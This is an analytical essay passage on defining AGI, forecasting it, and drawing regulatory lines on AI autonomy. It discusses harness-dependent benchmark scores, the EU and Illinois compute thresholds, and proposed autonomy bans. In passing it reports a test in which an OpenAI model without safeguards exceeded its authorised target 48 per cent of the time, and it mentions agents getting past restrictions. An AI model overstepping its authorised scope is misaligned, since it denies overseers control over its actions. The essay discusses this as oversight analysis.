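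A vague idea of AGI can still be useful in an argument. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI transforms the world within a decade. Both sides agree that AI is broadly a normal technology before "strong AGI". The term lets them say where their forecasts diverge, even if nobody knows exactly when strong AGI would begin.

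### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Players must work out each game's rules and aim by trial and error, and the scoring compares the number of actions they take with the number humans needed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives the results of OpenAI's newest model in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it has and what it remembers.

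| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

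OpenAI had already found how much this matters with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

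Each harness suits a different purpose. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface, and giving every model the same interface makes comparisons fair. OpenAI prefers settings close to those in the products people use.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on the 99.9 per cent score. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

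ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change", and ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt says much the same on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Such a change can still fall short of AGI. A large jump on one test is evidence of a large improvement in the abilities it measures, but ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires many others.

The question "Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?" therefore has no definite answer until someone defines AGI. If AGI were defined as scoring 90 per cent on these games, the questioner would also have to name a harness, since the same model would pass in one and fail in the other.

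Other questions still make sense. Astra is much better at the games than Sol, scoring 62.7 per cent in the standard harness against Sol's 7.8. Many reports, including TNW's launch coverage, compared Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9, which came from the other harness. People can also ask whether Astra learns a game as efficiently as a person. In the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, so by this measure it does. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating humans from AI even when AI could finish the games, and says the results changed this picture. It also makes sense to ask whether Astra could learn a new job as efficiently, but the results on these games don't show that.

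### Two dates for general AI

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs separate questions on the first "weakly general" AI system and the "first general AI system". The table gives the median forecast for each at four times.

| When Metaculus users made the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
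| 4 September 2026 | not available | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The 2025 figures come from the question page *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). A reader of the AI Futures Project blog noted the figure for 4 September.

"When will AGI arrive?" has no single answer here, since the two October medians are more than three years apart. The separate questions are better formed because each has its own criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the stricter question on another forecasting site, lists its criteria. A single system has to pass a two-hour conversation test, using text, images and sound, in which judges try to expose it as an AI. It also has to assemble a model car. People can forecast when a system will do that without considering the task the essence of intelligence.

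The criteria also help explain why forecasters seem to expect superintelligence before general AI. On another Metaculus question, the median forecast is that the first superintelligent AI will appear about 28 months after weakly general AI. Added to September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first *general* system. The sum is rough, because medians don't strictly add and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. But one can imagine a system that outthinks everybody and can't yet assemble a model car, as one would expect if "general AI" combines abilities that develop at different speeds.

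Metaculus also gives a range around each median, and for weakly general AI the October range began on 23 September 2026, a month before the forecast was made. Some forecasters may not have updated their answers. Others may think that a suitable system already exists and nobody has run the tests, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AGI won't be obvious when it comes.

Between 4 September and 26 October, the median forecast for the first general system moved more than two years earlier. Astra's release in early September is a likely reason, though the medians don't include forecasters' reasons. The question's criteria are rather arbitrary, but they are fixed, so the change is evidence that people now expect the listed abilities sooner.

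### Tool or agent

The black-or-white fallacy is the opposite mistake, treating a matter of degree as all-or-nothing. Richard Dawkins, the biologist who wrote the New Statesman essay on the poverty line, blames it on what he calls the discontinuous mind. Evolution is his main example. Every animal belonged to the same species as its parents, so there was never a first human, yet people still ask who it was. Asking which company will build the first AGI, without saying what would count as AGI, is a similar mistake.

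In *The Fallacy of Gray* (2008), Yudkowsky warns against overcorrecting for black-and-white thinking by treating all greys as the same shade. His point is compatible with Dawkins's, because some greys can be much darker than others even if nobody can say where grey becomes black. A person who says only that chatbots and agents are both "somewhere on the spectrum" avoids the mistake Dawkins describes but comes close to the one Yudkowsky describes.

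The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the education researcher Anoush Margaryan disagree about whether AI is a tool or an agent. Margaryan's *AI is not an agent* (2025) quotes Harari as saying on television that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Harari made a similar case at Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). Marr's *When AI Becomes The New Immigrant* reports that he compared AI there to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or kill somebody.

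"AI" covers both S0 and S10, but the knife describes S10 much better than S0. S0 can suggest a bad use of a knife, but a person has to pick the knife up. The relevant evidence is what a particular system can do before anyone intervenes.

Harari's further claim that AI can learn and change by itself needs separate evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a system like o3 can't acquire lasting new skills from experience, because only retraining changes the model. Astra learns in a sense when it works out a new game while playing it, but that doesn't improve the model for the next player. An agent that saves records of its work is somewhere between this temporary learning and acquiring lasting skills.

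Harari's warning that AI could take power from people requires only that some systems act in ways people can't control, not that AI is an agent *instead of* a tool. His wording at Davos, that AI is "not just another tool", is easier to defend than the version he gave on television.

Margaryan holds that an agent must act with "forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity", and that machines currently lack these features. Some of these features can be tested for. If forethought means planning ahead, Astra's notes on the games contain plans several moves long. Self-reactiveness may mean checking one's own progress and adjusting. When Astra could run code, it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

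Margaryan could answer that planning software only imitates forethought, and she does object to equating "algorithmic functionality with agency". In that case the plans are not evidence against her, but she would need to say what behaviour would be. If no behaviour could count, the claim that machines aren't agents follows from her definition and doesn't help anyone predict what S10 will do to their calendar.

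Her position is stronger when she recommends that AI *should* remain a tool under human control. Evidence that some systems act by themselves doesn't refute that recommendation, and may be a reason to follow it. The slogan "AI is a tool" could undermine it, because an office that took the slogan as a description might not check what its new agent can do without permission.

### Different in kind from everything before

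AgentMa's forum post *But AI is Different* (2026) criticises another all-or-nothing claim. When someone argues from history that people have overstated a risk from AI, others reply that AI is different in kind, so the precedent doesn't apply. For example, people have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, which might suggest that they can control AI. The reply is that slaves had broadly human goals and limited power, whereas a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien.

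AgentMa finds the same pattern in arguments about self-improvement. A sceptic says AI isn't improving itself, since no firm is sacking its programmers to buy computing power. The reply is that a system a step beyond human ability would get around the constraints that seem to apply today.

AgentMa objects that evidence from present systems can't count against this premise. However badly a present system performs, the argument is about a future one, which is always assumed to be too powerful for the comparison to apply. AgentMa thinks this helps explain why people with the same facts can put the risk at 1 per cent or at 50.

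The complaint is fair when someone says only that "AI is different." It is much weaker when they name the difference and explain why the precedent depends on it. Controlling a population depended partly on guards being able to see what people were doing and react in time. An agent may act too fast for that, as Kolt feared. People can test whether monitors keep up.

OpenAI, for example, tests whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its intended scope. OpenAI says that Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. This is weak evidence that Astra is controllable, because it comes from one test by the company selling the model. But another test could contradict the claim, so it is open to evidence in a way that "AI is different" isn't. Claims about self-improvement are also open to evidence, now that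 economists have stated a condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

AgentMa also argues that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable. This argument applies equally to confident predictions that AI will be easy to control.

A reader, Vivek S, replied that the usefulness of precedents depends on the question. The history of other technologies is a decent guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but a much worse guide to whether AI will automate all human cognitive work, since televisions and telephones had no comparable way of doing so. Someone could therefore expect offices to adopt agents as slowly as factories adopted electric motors, and still think experience with motors is little help in stopping an agent that is trying to get past a restriction.

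## Rules and the objection that any line is arbitrary

Someone can agree that S10 is very different from S0 and still object to any rule that treats them differently. Such a rule would permit autonomy up to some point and forbid it beyond that. The objector says that any choice of point would be arbitrary, so nobody should draw a line. The large difference between the two ends doesn't fully answer this objection, because the objection is about what people should do.

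### Sixty months or fifty-nine

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar objection in *Louisville Gas v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky charged 20 cents per $100 to register a mortgage, but nothing if the loan fell due within five years. A gas company borrowing for thirty years complained of unequal treatment, and the Court agreed. It said two mortgages might be identical except that one fell due after 60 months and the other after 59, and it called the distinction arbitrary.

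Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes and three others dissented. Holmes wrote that because the law distinguishes night from day and childhood from maturity, somebody has to fix a point where one becomes the other. The point looks arbitrary on its own because it could just as well be a little to either side. But there is "no mathematical or logical way of fixing it precisely", so he thought courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it was "very wide of any reasonable mark".

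Justice Louis Brandeis, who also dissented, listed numerical limits that the Court had already upheld. One law required fire inspections in hotels with 50 rooms but not in those with 49. Another required mines to provide a washroom if 20 workers asked for one, but not if 19 did.

The majority had a better argument than the 59-month comparison. It accepted that Kentucky could charge more for longer loans, but it saw no good reason to tax one group and exempt the other. Without such a reason, moving the cutoff wouldn't have helped.

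Brandeis thought there was a reason for the five-year line. Long-term lenders usually held bonds that kept their names off the register, so they often escaped the state's ordinary property tax. Short-term lenders were easier to find and usually had to pay it. The registration tax on long-term loans made up some of the difference. The five-year line was therefore a proxy for being likely to escape the property tax, and the dispute was over whether it was a good enough proxy.

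### Where to put a line and whether to have one

The exact position of a line can be arbitrary, in that nearby positions would have worked about as well, even when there is a good reason to treat the two sides differently. The voting age could have been 17 or 19 instead of 18, but the decision to have one isn't arbitrary, because there is a good reason to let adults vote and not toddlers.

Fearnside, the textbook author whom Walton quotes on the driving age, includes the voting age in the same list. He adds that if a line turns out to be a poor choice, people can pick another arbitrary point. Many countries did this when they lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, without concluding that there should be no voting age.

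Fearnside also imagines a student who can't join a class because it has reached its limit of 60 and protests that one more doesn't matter. The student may be right that 61 would be fine. But the next student could make the same argument, and so could the two-hundredth. An argument that would admit everybody is an argument against having a limit, and it needs a better premise, such as that the room is big enough.

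A company can avoid drawing a line on autonomy by letting S10 do everything it lets S0 do, or by banning every system in the series, including S0. Either policy is still a choice, and avoiding an awkward boundary doesn't make it sensible.

A line can also be drawn on the wrong quantity, which was the majority's complaint about Kentucky. Suppose a company let agents spend money only if their names began with a letter from A to M. The rule would be sharp, but moving the line to P wouldn't improve it, because an agent's name has no bearing on whether it should be allowed to spend money. So it helps to ask what the number in a rule is meant to measure.

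### Ten million billion billion operations

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy". The phrase sets no level, so it covers S0 as well as S10. The Act's best-known number applies to the models inside these systems. Under *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers).

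The amount of computing used to train a model stands in for its capability, because a developer can estimate the computing before training starts but can only find out what the model can do by testing it.

Models just below and just above the line may be almost the same, but their developers have different duties. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, the basic duties include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training material. Above the line, developers must also try to find the model's weaknesses, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. Releasing the model under an open licence doesn't automatically exempt them.

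A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations to avoid the extra duties, but this might not work. The number only creates a presumption, and under *Article 51* the European Commission can also classify a model by decision if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, to allow for better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Cheaper computing pushes more models over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it, but better algorithms get more ability out of each operation, which is a reason to lower it. If a new method needs only a quarter of the computing, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations can match an older one trained with 1.6 × 10²⁵, even though only the older one is over the threshold.

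Governments have mostly noticed the first effect. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission has the power to revise the threshold, but by April 2026 it had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). He expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Commission has been able to fine developers of models above the threshold since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

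The training-compute threshold also can't separate chatbots from agents. S0 and S10 may run on the same model and so have the same training compute. GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores from ARC Prize with the same training compute, because only the software around the model changed. The threshold is therefore a reasonable starting point for assessing what a model could do, but a poor guide to what a particular product is allowed to do.

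### Half a billion dollars

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The act sets two numerical thresholds. It applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, the developer counts as "large" and has many more duties.

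Illinois's threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in a 2023 presidential order, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. It is ten times the EU's threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the EU's but not Illinois's.

The $500 million revenue threshold is a proxy for size. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* describes it as "tailored to capture only the largest entities". A firm with revenues of $499 million must publish a short report on each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk. A firm with $501 million must also publish a safety framework, regularly send the state a summary of any risks it has found in its internal use of its models and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every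 year.

A revenue threshold is a reasonable way to decide who can afford an auditor, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but had nothing to sell yet would count as small, however powerful its model.

The Act closes some obvious loopholes. A company can't stay under the $500 million revenue line by splitting into subsidiaries, because affiliates' revenues count. It also can't keep a model under 10²⁶ operations by leaving some of the training for later, because the total includes any fine-tuning it does afterwards. But the definition doesn't mention the computing that a large model uses to write training material for a smaller one. A firm near the revenue line might also gain a year by delaying some income past 31 December. The state agency may recommend changes in a yearly report, starting in 2029, but the legislature would have to pass them,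 which is usually slower than the EU's procedure.

The Act also draws a line on autonomy, in words. One kind of catastrophic risk involves a model that carries out a cyberattack or a theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". S6 has oversight, since the user approves each action. S10, working overnight, probably has none. S7, whose user approves actions in batches, and S8, whose user reads a report afterwards, are borderline cases.

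Rules can sensibly use both numbers and vague words. A company needs to know in advance whether it must hire an auditor, so a numerical threshold is useful there. Vague words are enough when it lists the disasters its model might cause, because it can include the doubtful ones.

### Agents that write their own code

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose a limit on autonomy itself. The four researchers, who work at Hugging Face, place agents on a sliding scale with five levels:

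1. The model's text has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that the developer wrote.
3. The model chooses which function to run and with what details.
4. The model decides in a loop what to do next and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

They call the fifth level fully autonomous and think nobody should build it.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product descriptions and news coverage, and considered how autonomy affects fourteen values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They conclude that the more control people give up, the greater the risk. They cite a 1980 incident in which American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The survey relies on judgement and does not measure how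 often agents at each level do harm.

They draw the line at the fifth level because, up to the fourth, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, block contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can cause security breaches that the developers didn't foresee.

This line doesn't fall between any two neighbours in the series from S0 to S10. S3 is probably allowed, even though it writes and runs code, which seems to put it at the fifth level. The researchers define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and S3's sealed environment is a constraint. An S10 that uses a calendar, an email account and the same sealed environment would be allowed too, although it works all day without being asked. An S8 that can run any command on its user's computer would not be allowed. The researchers could defend this result, because the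 developer of that S10 at least knows which tools it has and can take one away.

"Predefined constraints" is too vague for a rule. Every program runs under some constraints, if only the computer's own permissions, so a company could claim that its agent never goes beyond them. Another company might set strict limits that its agent can get past, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, and an inspector would have to decide whether those limits count.

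The vagueness weakens the argument much less. The six agents in *Agents of Chaos* could run any command and rewrite their own instructions, so they are clear cases of what the researchers oppose. A person can oppose building such agents without deciding what to say about S3.

A more serious difficulty is that the reason for stopping at the fifth level is a matter of degree. An agent at the fourth level can already take more routes than its developer could test or foresee. If risk rises at every level, the paper gives a reason for less autonomy at all of them, and the case for a ban at one level depends on how much worse unforeseen code is than an unforeseen sequence of familiar actions. Unforeseen code seems likely to be much worse when the agent has an open internet connection, but not when it doesn't.

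Mitchell and colleagues also say they found no clear benefit in full autonomy. Programmers now have plenty of use for agents that write and run code, but the researchers could answer that this benefit comes from agents that work within limits, which their proposal allows.

### Handling the borderline systems

One way to handle borderline systems is to draw the line well short of the danger. Brandeis's list includes a law that kept factories making carbon black, a sooty powder, at least ten miles from any town. Soot can travel farther than that, but a factory beyond the limit was unlikely to bother anybody. A company worried about S8 could likewise require approval of every action, as in S6, and never have to argue about S7.

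The margin restricts some harmless cases, such as a factory at nine miles with a good filter. With agents, a margin that relies on people's attention can also exhaust it, because a user who has to approve forty routine emails one by one may stop reading them.

Another way to draw a line is to judge each case. Holmes allowed for this when he said that a line may be "gradually picked out by successive decisions". The European Commission does this when it uses its power to classify a model that falls below the threshold, which makes the rule harder to game. But judging each case takes time and expertise. Arab 48 reports that the Commission draws on a scientific panel of 60 experts, and that in October 2026 it was still reviewing more than 30 firms' answers to questions it had sent in late August. Developers also can't be sure in advance what the Commission will decide, which matters when a training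 run takes months.

A stricter approach is to treat a line as crossed unless somebody can show that it hasn't been. In August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter controls. This approach gives a company a reason to test thoroughly, because it needs precautions until it has ruled the danger out. If it needed them only once it had proof of danger, it could avoid them by not testing.

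However many times a model fails at a dangerous task, testers can't completely rule out that it would succeed. If it would succeed in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing only failures falls to 5 per cent after about 3/p attempts. So after 300 failures without a success, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. To say with the same confidence that it succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts, they need about 30,000 failures without a success. A company that uses "cannot rule out" as its standard therefore still has to decide how small a chance it will ignore, which is another somewhat arbitrary line. If it ignores none, every model counts as dangerous, and the label doesn't help anyone decide which models to worry about.

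Rule-makers can also replace one big step with several small ones. Brandeis described an Illinois inheritance tax that took 3 per cent of a legacy of $10,000 but 4 per cent of the whole of one of $10,001, so the extra dollar left the heir $99.04 worse off. Oklahoma taxed mortgages better, charging 2 cents per $100 on loans of under two years and rising by 2 cents a year to 10 cents at five years. A borrower there who went from 59 months to 60 paid 2 cents more per $100, while one in Kentucky paid 20 cents more.

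A company could treat agents the same way, with a spending limit that rises as an agent does more jobs without mistakes. There would be more boundaries, but managers would have less reason to argue about any of them. The drawback is complexity, which a large firm with lawyers can handle more easily than a small one.

### When a line is worse than none

The critics' best reply is that a badly placed line can do more harm than having no line. Suppose an office has 100 AI systems and ten of them are dangerous, but the manager doesn't know which. With no rule, she looks briefly at all 100 and spots five of the dangerous ones. With a rule, she studies only the systems above some line and spots 90 per cent of the dangerous ones there. If eight of the ten are above the line, she finds about seven. If only four are, she finds three or four, which is fewer than she would have found without the rule.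 At these invented rates, the rule helps only if at least six of the ten are above the line.

Lines can fail like this in practice. A threshold based on training compute might miss a small model that runs as an agent with access to a company's bank account, and a buyer told that the model is below the threshold might assume it is safe. Developers may also design products to fall just short of a line, so that it covers few of the cases it was meant for.

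But this reply contradicts the original objection. If drawing a line in one place can be worse than drawing none, and drawing it in another place can be better, then the places aren't all equally arbitrary. Someone who says that 10²⁵ is too low, or that revenue is a poor measure of danger, is arguing about where lines should go and what they should measure, and needs evidence about actual systems to support the claim.

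The harm from a misplaced line depends largely on how the cases below it are treated. The manager ignored everything below hers. The EU, by contrast, still requires documentation from developers whose models fall below 10²⁵, and Illinois still requires incident reports from firms with less than $500 million, provided their models are large enough. The manager could likewise study the systems above her line closely and briefly check the rest. She would then find at least five of the ten dangerous systems wherever she put the line, though it would take some extra work.
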